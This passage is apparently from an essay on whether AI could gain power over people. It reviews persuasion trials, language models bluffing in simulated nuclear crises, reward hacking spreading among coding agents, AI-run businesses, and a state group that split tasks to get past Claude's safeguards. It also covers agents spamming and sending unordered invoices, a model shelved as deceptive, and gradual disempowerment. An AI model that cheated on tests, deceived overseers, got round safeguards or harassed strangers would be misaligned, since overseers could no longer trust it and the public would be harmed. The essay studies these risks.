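| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During the coaching, debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The table's last row compares them only with the AI in that round of the study. Measured the same way, the AI led by 6.0 points before coaching, so the gap may have narrowed a little. None of the 275 people in the first two trials did better than the average AI.

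The AI's main advantage was speed. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. When the AI was limited to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it tied with the coached debaters. Across groups, the number of claims strongly predicted persuasiveness, whether or not the claims were true, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

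At human speed, the AI was about as persuasive as some of the world's best debaters, but no better. Outside an experiment, however, an AI would have no reason to slow down, and it could hold millions of conversations at once.

The fourth trial measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, people gave 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser and 21.3 pence more after talking to the AI. The difference is large in percentage terms, but giving away pennies from an unexpected bonus is very different from giving up savings or breaking the law.

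Most of the effect on opinions wore off. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 participants from the first three trials again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. This fading would matter less to an AI that needed to persuade someone only once, for example to hand over a password. An AI that needed lasting supporters would have to keep talking to them, and the trials did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

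Among people who initially opposed the AI's position, 48% ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. This matters because people's refusal to cooperate with an AI would not stop it if it could find a single willing supplier. However, the participants were strangers paid to have a conversation, and few had anything to lose by changing their minds, whereas a guard at a data centre would have rules to follow and colleagues to consult. Each participant also faced only one persuader at a time, so the trials cannot show how much of the effect would remain if an equally good AI argued the other side.

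### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Outwitting an opponent is different from persuading someone who has no plans of their own. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both sides secretly chose from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each side also announced what it intended to do, truthfully or not. Some crises had a deadline, while others could run for up to 40 turns.

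| Model | Wins and losses without a deadline | Wins and losses with a deadline | Games in which it crossed the threshold of nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 79% |

The win records exclude three games in which a model played against itself. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most effective deceiver. When the stakes were low, it did what it had announced 84% of the time, but at the middle levels of escalation it went further than announced in 70% of cases, and its opponents never adjusted.

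In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually held back. It had the larger nuclear arsenal, but its opponents did not expect it to use the weapons, and it lost every one of these games against another model. Under a deadline, its reputation for restraint helped it. In one game it appeared restrained for 18 turns, then chose a wide nuclear campaign just before time ran out. A rule that simulated accidents turned this into all-out war.

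The models reasoned at length about what their rivals believed and often predicted their moves well, but they were sometimes badly wrong at decisive moments. Gemini 3 Flash once noted that its opponent's repeated bluffs might hide preparations for a real strike, then predicted that no strike would come. In another game, Claude Sonnet 4 was close to winning and mistook GPT-5.2's restraint for weakness, shortly before GPT-5.2 escalated and won. Misjudgements like these lead to war in Goldstein's bargaining model.

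No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when it was losing badly. The mildest move any of them made was to return to its starting position. Nuclear moves led the other side to back down only a quarter of the time. If systems like these advised governments, they might miss a peaceful settlement that both sides would prefer to war.

No people played in Payne's games, so the games do not show that AI can outwit people. He does cite an earlier comparison in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, but being more aggressive does not mean they played better. The samples are also small, and GPT-5.2 played only four games without a deadline. The scenarios with deadlines may have differed from the others in other ways. The models were playing assigned characters in a game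 with a winner, and no one would die if they escalated.

GPT-5.2's change of behaviour under a deadline matters more for premise 3 than the win rates do. Someone who had tested it only in the open-ended crises would have judged it too cautious. Detection relies partly on such tests, and here adding a deadline was enough to make their results misleading.

### Chess without a rook or a queen

The models in Payne's games were close enough in ability that each could beat the others. Chess programs, by contrast, are so far ahead of people that organisers can test how many pieces a program must give up before a person has an even chance. Volunteers have adapted one program, Leela Chess Zero, to play without some of its starting pieces and to exploit typical human mistakes. Human players' ratings provide a scale for the results. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about three-quarters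 of the available points in their games. International masters are usually rated around 2400 and grandmasters around 2500.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a tournament in which the chess program Leela played strong club players and masters, who each had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. Playing without one of its rooks, Leela won 18 of 31 games, drew 8 and lost 5 against opponents with an average rating of 2166. It ran on a home computer, played up to 12 games at once, and moved at the speed of blitz chess, where each side has only a few minutes for the game. In every game a human won, the human scored at least 97% on one measure of accuracy.

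The next table gives the rating at which a person should break even. The first two rows are the project's estimates, and the others come from the program's blitz results.

| What the program gives up | Time for the human | Break-even rating |
|---|---|---|
| A knight | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | About 2600 |
| A rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | About 2400 |
| A rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | About 2900 |
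| A queen, in return for one enemy knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | About 2600 |

Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* explains that extra time helps the weaker player much more than the stronger one. The project estimates that when its chess program starts without a rook, the difference between blitz and a long game amounts to about 600 rating points. A person who starts a rook ahead is already winning and mainly needs time to avoid mistakes. Similarly, a society that began with nearly all the resources might not have to be as clever as an AI if it had long enough to check each decision.

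Even a little extra thinking time can matter. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a challenge in which the grandmaster Larry Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who could beat the program over 30 consecutive blitz games after it had given up its queen for a knight. The program scored over 86% against the strongest early challengers, so Kaufman allowed players an extra second a move. The extra second, together with practice, lowered the program's rating by more than 100 points. Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, was still the only player to finish ahead, winning by 20 points to 14.

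As chess programs have improved, they have also become better at overcoming a missing piece. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024), an earlier program, Komodo Dragon, started without a knight in three matches against grandmasters and had 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses. A version of Leela trained for such games later played with the same handicap against Aleksandr Lenderman, also a grandmaster, and had 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses. Since the handicap and the class of opponent were the same, the improvement came from skill.

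*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of online games with larger handicaps, suggests that playing the program is a good way to correct the assumption that structural advantages always beat intelligence. Its author also suspects that the online results overstate the program's strength. A beginner who replied to the analysis had beaten the program when it started without its bishops and knights. He traded off the remaining pieces until so few were left that he could check every reply it might make. Skill depends on having options, and someone who cannot outthink an opponent may still be able to reduce them.

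The chess handicaps are also smaller than they sound. On the traditional scale, where a pawn is worth 1 point and a queen 9, each side starts with 39 points, not counting the king. A program without its queen still has 30, or 77% of its opponent's total. With only a king, it could not win however well it played. An AI with no money, legal rights or machines of its own would begin with far less than 77% of humanity's resources.

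Chess is a poor model of the world for other reasons too. The rules never change, both players see the whole board, and the program has played an enormous number of practice games. A human player may not recruit allies, add pieces, refuse to play or switch off the computer. Kaufman's prize rules also barred people from using a chess program, whereas a government that feared an AI would use other AIs against it. But some differences favour the machine, because an AI, unlike a chess program, could add to its resources during the contest by earning money, winning supporters and running more copies of itself.

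### Cheating that spreads between agents

Running more copies would help an AI against a coalition only if the copies worked together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested a simpler kind of influence between AIs in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, each a separate run of a language model. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests used to check their answers was wrong, so a correct program would fail it. The agents had instructions to report errors like this and not to write code aimed at passing particular tests.

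Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' code submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. After seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

Catching the cheat only partly solved the problem. In one experiment, a second AI reviewed each submission and approved 1 of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated, though nearly all of them could see that the reviewer had rejected it. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not show whether the cheat had passed, compared with 82% when it marked the cheat as accepted.

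Vaid also placed agents in 12 networks of 256 agents each and planted one cheat in each network. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Cheating reached 30% after three rounds when the honest agents kept quiet, but 12% when they posted warnings. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so how far cheating spreads depends heavily on the task.

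The agents seem to have imitated each other rather than recruited each other. When the cheating agent also recommended its method in the team chat, no more agents followed it (53 of 84) than when it sent no message (54 of 84). This falls short of organised action, in which a group has a common aim, divides up the work and sticks to its plan even when some members would gain by leaving. These agents needed none of that, because each could get its own code accepted by copying a trick.

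Cheating carried over to new problems mainly within a single conversation. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on another problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those who had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had not. A conspiracy of AIs would need a more reliable way than such notes to pass on its aims.

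The results are still relevant to how people might keep AIs in check. A developer who tested only single agents would have found that the model usually obeyed the rule, and would have missed how it behaved with other agents. However, the reviewer rejected nearly every attempt to cheat, even though it ran the same model as the agents that cheated and might have shared their faults. It had nothing to gain by approving the cheating, which might not be true in a takeover.

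The models also differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the experiments, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid points out that the tasks were all programming problems with one faulty test, and that the researchers planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. It is therefore unclear how often such habits would start on their own, or whether more serious violations would spread the same way.

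### Novices in a biology laboratory

An AI without a body would also depend on people to do physical work. A small group planning an attack might turn to AI for the practical skill that Aum Shinrikyo's scientists lacked. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI could provide that skill. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a set of biology tasks. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading AI models of the time.

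Of the group with AI, 5.2% completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it. With only nine successes in total, this difference is not meaningful. The group with AI did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further before failing. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6 times. Far fewer people succeeded than they had expected, so the trial could easily have missed even a doubling of the odds. The results make a very large benefit from those models unlikely but do not rule out a moderate one.

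Novices did much better with AI on tasks done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. In the laboratory, much of the difficulty seems to have been practical skill, or recognising when something had gone wrong. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, as one would expect if much of the knowledge they needed was tacit.

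The models in the laboratory trial date from the summer of 2025, and AI has advanced a lot since. In "System Card: Claude Opus 5.5" (September 2026), Anthropic treated that model as having reached its lower risk threshold for biology, which concerns help with weapons that already exist. This is the company's judgement about the model, not a measurement of what beginners can do with it. The trial's participants also made limited use of the AI they had. Four in ten of those with access never showed it a photograph of their work, so a newer model might help such people more just by asking for one.

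## What AI in use has gained in markets and in computer security

People in experiments have little to lose, but in markets customers spend their own money, and in computer security companies defend their own networks. If intelligence brings power, AI systems or the people who use them should already have gained something in these settings from AI's rapid progress.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025, and the previous record for one year was four. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

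None of this gave the models money or authority. The companies that own them choose the problems and publish the answers. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for the mathematical results OpenAI released in October, but that he expected some to become useful once people understand the ideas in them. Other mathematical discoveries could matter sooner, such as the weaknesses in internet cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI found while testing unreleased models.

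The companies earn money mainly by selling access to their models. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue, a projection from recent subscriptions and usage, was $50 billion at the end of November. The company had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the last quarter. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November, raising $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The money goes to the companies, which fits a prediction Grace made in 2022. She thought AI systems would generally receive no wages, since they do not need pay to motivate them, and would gain power more slowly if the proceeds went to their owners.

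A more capable AI model does not always make more money, even for its owners. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the two top models on a capability index kept by the research group Epoch AI. Yet *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the model's debut was disappointing and that OpenAI's revenue had not risen for two months.

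Epoch's own tests suggest one reason. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models some of the group's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and the best two scored 65%. They explain that benchmarks often consist of tasks that are easy to grade, and that companies sometimes train models to do well on them. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including the two that lead the index, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

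### Businesses run by AI

Running a business is a more direct test of whether an AI can use its abilities to make money, because customers may haggle, cheat or stay away. In 2025 Anthropic put a version of its model Claude in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office. The first version lost money, and Anthropic concluded that it would not have hired Claude for the job.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools, in which weeks with a loss largely disappeared. One of the most useful changes was a procedure that made the AI shopkeeper check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price, instead of promising a low price and fast delivery. Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper an AI boss, which cut the number of discounts by about 80% but approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. The boss and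 the shopkeeper ran on the same underlying model and had many of the same blind spots.

The shopkeeper dealt well with honest customers but badly with mischievous ones. During a vote on a name for the AI boss, an employee convinced the shopkeeper, without any evidence, that a whole department had backed one name, and it then announced that a member of staff had been elected chief executive. The shopkeeper and its boss were also ready to agree to a type of onion contract that American law has banned since 1958. Reporters from the *Wall Street Journal* later talked an AI-run vending machine into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Language models have out-argued champion debaters, but a persuasive system can evidently still be easy to persuade. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful made them behave like a friend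 who wants to be nice.

Andon Labs, the start-up that built the shop with Anthropic, has since tried larger businesses. In April 2026 it gave Mona, an AI that runs on Google's Gemini, $21,000 to open a café in Stockholm with human baristas. Mona obtained permits, advertised for staff and found suppliers. But *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that by mid-May Mona had spent over $16,000 and sold only $5,700 worth of goods. It had ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and tinned tomatoes that were in none of the café's dishes, apparently because it forgot earlier orders. High setup costs could explain the early losses, but the café was still unprofitable in November. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days the AI cost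 at least as much to run as the café took in.

These AI managers also have limited authority. At Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco, an AI called Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and people reviewed the decision and carried it out (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*). Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote, according to Stan (2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*).

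In Andon Labs' latest trial, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three leading models each started five online businesses, and all 15 lost money. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that each business had $1,000, a bank account, a web browser and the ability to start more agents. The rules prohibited unsolicited messages to customers.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
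|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first because it did very little. It turned away paying customers because it took a rule about delivery within 24 hours too literally. Claude Fable 5.2 sold funeral programmes and energy reports for builders but spent more on advertising than it earned. The losses do not include the cost of running the models.

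Few people could make a new business profitable in 77 hours either, and nobody tested a human-run business under the same rules. However, Claude Fable 5.2 turned 1.7% of clicks on its advertisements into sales, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people, which suggests that people would have done better.

The models do much better in simulations. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, GPT-6 Astra ran a vending machine for a simulated year and finished with about $15,500 on average. Real businesses have to find customers who have never heard of them, which depends partly on reputation. This supports the critics' view that power depends on trust and connections, though a model with a large advertising budget could buy some of both.

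An AI with fewer rules may try to get round the people who refuse to deal with it. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each had $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. They earned nothing from customers. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its provider blocked them. It then sent strangers invoices for work they had not ordered, because the payment company would email these for it. Grok 4.5 collected addresses from a forum for job seekers and sent them so many advertisements that one recipient complained publicly. Together the two models billed strangers for $12,431.

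Ordinary social checks stopped this quickly. Email providers refused to cooperate, recipients complained, and Bottleneck Labs halted the offending agents and cancelled the invoices. But the agents had made little effort to hide, so their failure is weak evidence about how a more capable agent would fare if it tried to hide.

### When AI bargains for its owner

Better models seem to get better prices. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how 69 Anthropic employees let versions of Claude buy and sell belongings for them in December 2025. The agents interviewed each employee, then advertised, haggled and agreed deals without consulting them again. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

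Anthropic also ran three copies of the market in which nobody exchanged anything. In two of these, each employee had an even chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more and bought it for $2.45 less. Each difference is about an eighth of the $20 average price. The stronger model sold one broken bicycle for $65, while the weaker one sold it to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

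The employees with the weaker model did not notice that they were losing. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 was perfectly fair, and the employees with the stronger model rated theirs at 4.05. Of the 28 employees who had the stronger model in one mixed market and the weaker one in the other, 17 preferred their results with the stronger model and 11 preferred their results with the weaker one, a split that chance could easily produce.

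This is better evidence than the shops provided that intelligence brings an advantage over others, because the agents had similar goods, budgets and instructions. The advantage was small and went to the agent's owner. But people who do not know they are losing have no reason to complain, change agents or ask for new rules, so such an advantage could go undetected even without deception. The employees were also trading with colleagues for small sums, and might have checked prices more carefully in a larger sale, such as that of a house.

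### An espionage campaign and a theft

In computer security, opponents try much harder to win. "Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign", published by Anthropic in November 2025, describes hackers whom the company judged with high confidence to be a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and built a system that let Claude work with little supervision. They got around Claude's safeguards by dividing the work into innocent-looking tasks and telling Claude it was helping a security firm with defensive tests.

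Anthropic estimated that Claude then did 80 to 90% of the work, including finding weaknesses, obtaining passwords and sorting stolen data. People stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. The group broke into only a few of its targets. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as secret, so the hackers had to check its results. Anthropic noticed the activity, closed the accounts and warned the victims.

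Some outside security researchers complained that Anthropic had released too little technical detail for others to verify its account. They also doubted that the AI had done much that existing hacking tools could not. Even if Anthropic's percentages are right, the AI's share of the work is a poor measure of its share of power, because people chose the targets, deceived the model and kept what it stole. The AI gave them something like a larger staff, which is relevant to the worry that a small group could use AI to do without human helpers.

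Hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, in late October 2026, and the FBI blamed North Korea, The Record reported in "FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft..." (November 2026). Futurism reported in November that Binance's investigation had found months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

How much the AI mattered is in dispute. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's "Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says" (November 2026) that the tool was Binance's own and that the other steps needed no AI. If he is right, outsiders turned a trusted part of the company against it, much as Pizarro gave orders through a captured emperor, and the theft is not an example of a clever AI defeating its victims. Giving an AI tool more access makes it more useful to employees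 and also to anyone who hijacks it.

Neither case involved an AI pursuing power of its own, and neither shows how AI helps defenders. Defenders use it to find flaws before attackers do, although it now finds many flaws faster than people fix them. Successful defence rarely makes the news, so famous attacks are a poor guide to which side gains more from AI.

### Losing influence without a takeover

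*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people might lose power even if every AI stayed under its owner's control and nobody stole anything. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to function. Employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and songs or religions spread only if people like them enough to pass them on. If AI can fill these roles, institutions could keep running with less and less need to serve anyone.

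Most versions of the story start with the economy. A firm replaces some workers with AI because AI is cheaper, and its rivals do the same to keep up. As AI takes over more jobs, people earn less from work and have less to spend, so firms gain less by making what people want. Managers also hand decisions to AI to keep pace, as in the automated firms Patel expects. Owners may still receive the profits but understand less and less about what their companies do.

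The government then has less reason to listen to its citizens. A state that raises most of its money by taxing wages needs its people to be healthy, educated and willing to work. One that taxes a few automated firms is more like a state funded by oil, which can often ignore its people. Like the leaders of an AI-enabled coup, such a government would also have less to fear from strikes and refusals to obey. Elections might continue, but laws could become too complicated for voters or their representatives to understand without AI.

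Culture could change in a similar way. AI already writes text and music and keeps people company. If it produced most of what people read and took part in many of their conversations, ideas could spread because they suited AI systems or their owners, even if they harmed people. Harmful customs have usually been at some disadvantage because they depend on the people they harm to pass them on. AI could weaken that protection by spreading ideas itself.

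Kulveit and colleagues are most worried that these changes would reinforce one another. Voters who lost their jobs might demand a tax on AI, but automated firms would have money to lobby against it, and the government might fear falling behind other countries. People might campaign for change, but AI would produce much of what other voters read and heard. Today people can use the government to correct the economy, or public opinion to correct the government. That would get harder if they lost influence over all three at once. They might eventually be unable to secure even what they need to survive, though no AI had planned it.

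Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, doubts this if developers can make each AI reliably do what its user wants at little extra cost. People could then ask their AIs whether they were losing influence and what to do about it. He worries more that a few people would use obedient AI to seize power. Defenders of the theory reply that good advice does not remove the pressure to compete. A firm may know that automation will eventually hurt its owners and still automate because its rivals will.

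Another objection is that people would still own the machines. A retired person can live well on shares without working, and a government could give shares to every citizen. But shares are worth something only while courts protect the owners' rights, and in the feared scenario, the government that pays for those courts no longer depends on its citizens. The main dispute is whether it would still protect their rights. Constitutions and habits can outlast the conditions that produced them, but nobody knows for how long.

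Grace compares AI with companies, which are already powerful, pursue goals that differ from the public's and can do far more than any individual. Companies cause real problems, yet people keep them more or less under control. She says that if the argument about AI would also prove that companies must destroy the world, it is missing something. She suggests that companies may be safe because they consist of people, who can restrain them. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI will replace those people, so the comparison is reassuring only while companies need human staff.

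She also argues that an AI agent should be compared with a person who has the latest AI tools. The gap between them might be small for big, slow decisions, in which case AI would displace people slowly and governments could subsidise human involvement. A reader replied that a pair of AIs would beat a person paired with an AI, because the person would be slower. The business trials suggest that this has not yet happened in running a shop. The models forgot orders and were ready to agree an illegal contract until an employee stepped in, and the one that lost least in the latest trial sold nothing. But if models become even slightly better and cheaper than people, competition will start to work against human staff.

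### Whether distrust would hold AI back

People could also refuse to hand work to AI because they do not trust it. Grace thinks this is a serious handicap for AI systems that are only somewhat more capable than people with good tools. An employer cannot see what an AI values or predict how it will behave in a new situation. An AI with slightly wrong aims does the job less well. Even one with the right aims is risky if nobody can verify them, so an employer might reasonably choose a less capable system or a person. She concedes that employers may accept the risk if the AI is good enough.

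The best recent example in her favour is OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it could have sold at a time when it needed the revenue. Reuters reported in "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports" (September 2026) that OpenAI had dropped the model's planned October release. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it had permission to do.

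However, OpenAI, the seller, made this decision based on tests that customers could not have run. Distrust worked because the company looked for the problem, found it and acted on it. A model that hid its faults during testing would have passed. The delay was also short, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

Customers have been less cautious. OpenAI's revenue grew by 50% between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Landymore. Growth later slowed because of a disappointing model and customers who did not increase their spending, according to the reports, rather than because of distrust. In Project Deal, 46% of the employees said they would pay for an agent that bargained for them, though most had volunteered out of interest and all worked for an AI company.

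Buyers distrust an AI most when its failures are obvious and they suffer the loss themselves. A shopkeeper who gave away the stock would soon lose the job. Buyers distrust an AI less when its failures harm other people, as when Grok 4.5 pestered job seekers, or when the loss is too small to notice, as with the prices in Project Deal. An AI that wanted power would have good reason to be honest and useful until people relied on it, and by then it would be among the systems that buyers trusted most.

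Buyers could tell such an AI from a trustworthy one only if someone could check what it was really doing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, found that the most advanced models are becoming harder to oversee ("How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor", December 2026).

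## How far laws, institutions and morals lag behind technology

If AI systems are getting harder to oversee, people may need new laws and habits to keep them in check. Premise 4 is that these will not come in time. Most of the evidence is from earlier technologies, for which historians can date both the invention and the response.

The American sociologist William Ogburn named the problem "cultural lag" in 1922. He separated material things, such as machines and buildings, from the customs, laws and governments that people use to adjust to them. He thought that in modern times material things usually change first, and people keep old rules long after they stop working well.

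Ogburn's main example was industrial accidents in the United States. When most people worked with hand tools, accidents were rare and an injured worker could sue a careless employer. Factories and railways made injuries common, but the courts did not hold employers liable if the worker had accepted the risks of the job or if a fellow worker was at fault. Ogburn judged that the country needed automatic compensation for injured workers by some point between 1850 and 1870, but most industrial states introduced it only around 1915. Assuming that accident rates had been the same throughout as in the 1910s, he estimated that industrial accidents killed about 300,000 men between 1870 and 1910.

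The idea was already known, since Germany had a compensation law in the 1880s. Ogburn blamed the delay on legislatures that met only every two years, and on the fact that the people who were injured did not pass the laws. Courts also struck down several early laws. Once some had survived, the number of states with one in force rose from five at the start of 1912 to 40 by 1920.

The length of a law's lag depends on when the law should have passed, which is a matter of judgement, unlike the date it did pass. Even on Ogburn's own dates, the lag could be anything from 45 to 65 years. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* recounts how critics attacked the idea of cultural lag as subjective, yet many intellectuals kept using it into the 1950s.

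### Why laws tend to come late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that would cause delay even in a well-run country. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. City planners in 1900 could easily have limited the role of cars, but they had no reason to expect smog. Collingridge advised governments to prefer choices they could reverse.

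AI has already produced surprises of this kind. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who expect AI to change society gradually, give examples in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). Few observers foresaw that people would form attachments to AI companions, or that flattering chatbots would feed some users' delusions. Many predicted that AI would soon manipulate elections, which had not happened. A law written early might therefore have dealt with the wrong harm. Fortune (2023) reports that David van Weel, a NATO official, wanted governments to regulate quickly but warned that rules based on the AI of the time would be obsolete in two years. *Radical Optionality* points out that such uncertainty tempts governments to wait, which is also risky.

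Legal scholars call the gap between technology and the law the "pacing problem". In 2009 the writer Larry Downes claimed that technology changes exponentially, while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. This is too sweeping, since airliners fly no faster today than they did in the 1960s, while regulators have made them far safer. But it is a fair description of how AI looks to some of the people who build it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree.

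### Measuring the lag in rules and organisations

The biologist E. O. Wilson said in 2009 that humanity has "Paleolithic emotions, medieval institutions, and god-like technology". His remark groups together several delays that have different causes and have to be measured differently.

The lag in rules can be measured from the first clear evidence of serious harm to the date a binding rule takes effect. It can be very short. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, and automated trading seems to have played a part. Five weeks later, regulators approved automatic pauses in the trading of individual shares, which they could do without a new law.

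Organisations can take much longer, even when they want to change. The economic historian Paul David found that factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882. Owners first had to redesign buildings around production lines, retrain workers and give them more autonomy. One can measure this lag by how long productivity takes to rise or, for a safety measure, by how many organisations have adopted it after a given time.

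### Whether morals lag at all

Moral change is harder to measure, but surveys taken years apart give some evidence of it. In August 1945, 85% of Americans told Gallup that they approved of dropping atomic bombs on Japanese cities. In 2015, 56% told the Pew Research Center that the bombing had been justified. This decline may overstate how far morals have caught up with the weapon. In another 2015 survey, the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about an imaginary war, and a majority approved of a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians and save 20,000 American soldiers.

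The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue in *Unfit for the Future* (2012) that human moral psychology suits life in small groups with simple tools. People care most about those close to them and about the near future. They feel more for one victim they can picture than for thousands they cannot, and they feel more responsible for harm they cause than for harm they allow. These tendencies did little damage when nobody could affect distant strangers. Today a small group with modern weapons can kill millions, and large populations can change the climate together without anyone feeling guilty. Persson and Savulescu therefore want research into improving people's moral dispositions through drugs or other biomedical means as well as education.

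The main objection is that morals have changed much faster than human biology. Britain was one of the largest slave traders in the eighteenth century, but it banned the trade in 1807 and ended slavery in most of its colonies in the 1830s. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that people extend moral concern to outsiders when they feel secure and withdraw it when they feel threatened. If so, moral progress can be reversed, and an AI arms race could make people less concerned about foreigners when cooperation mattered most.

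People sometimes reach a moral verdict before a technology exists. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997. Less than a year later, European countries began signing a treaty against cloning humans, although nobody had cloned one. Some philosophers think the ban was wrong. Saying that morals lag implies that we know where they ought to end up, and people disagree about that far more than about whether factories should kill fewer workers. Moral lag is therefore the hardest of Wilson's delays to establish. Premise 4 does not depend much on it, because people who agree only that they want to survive can still restrain a dangerous machine.

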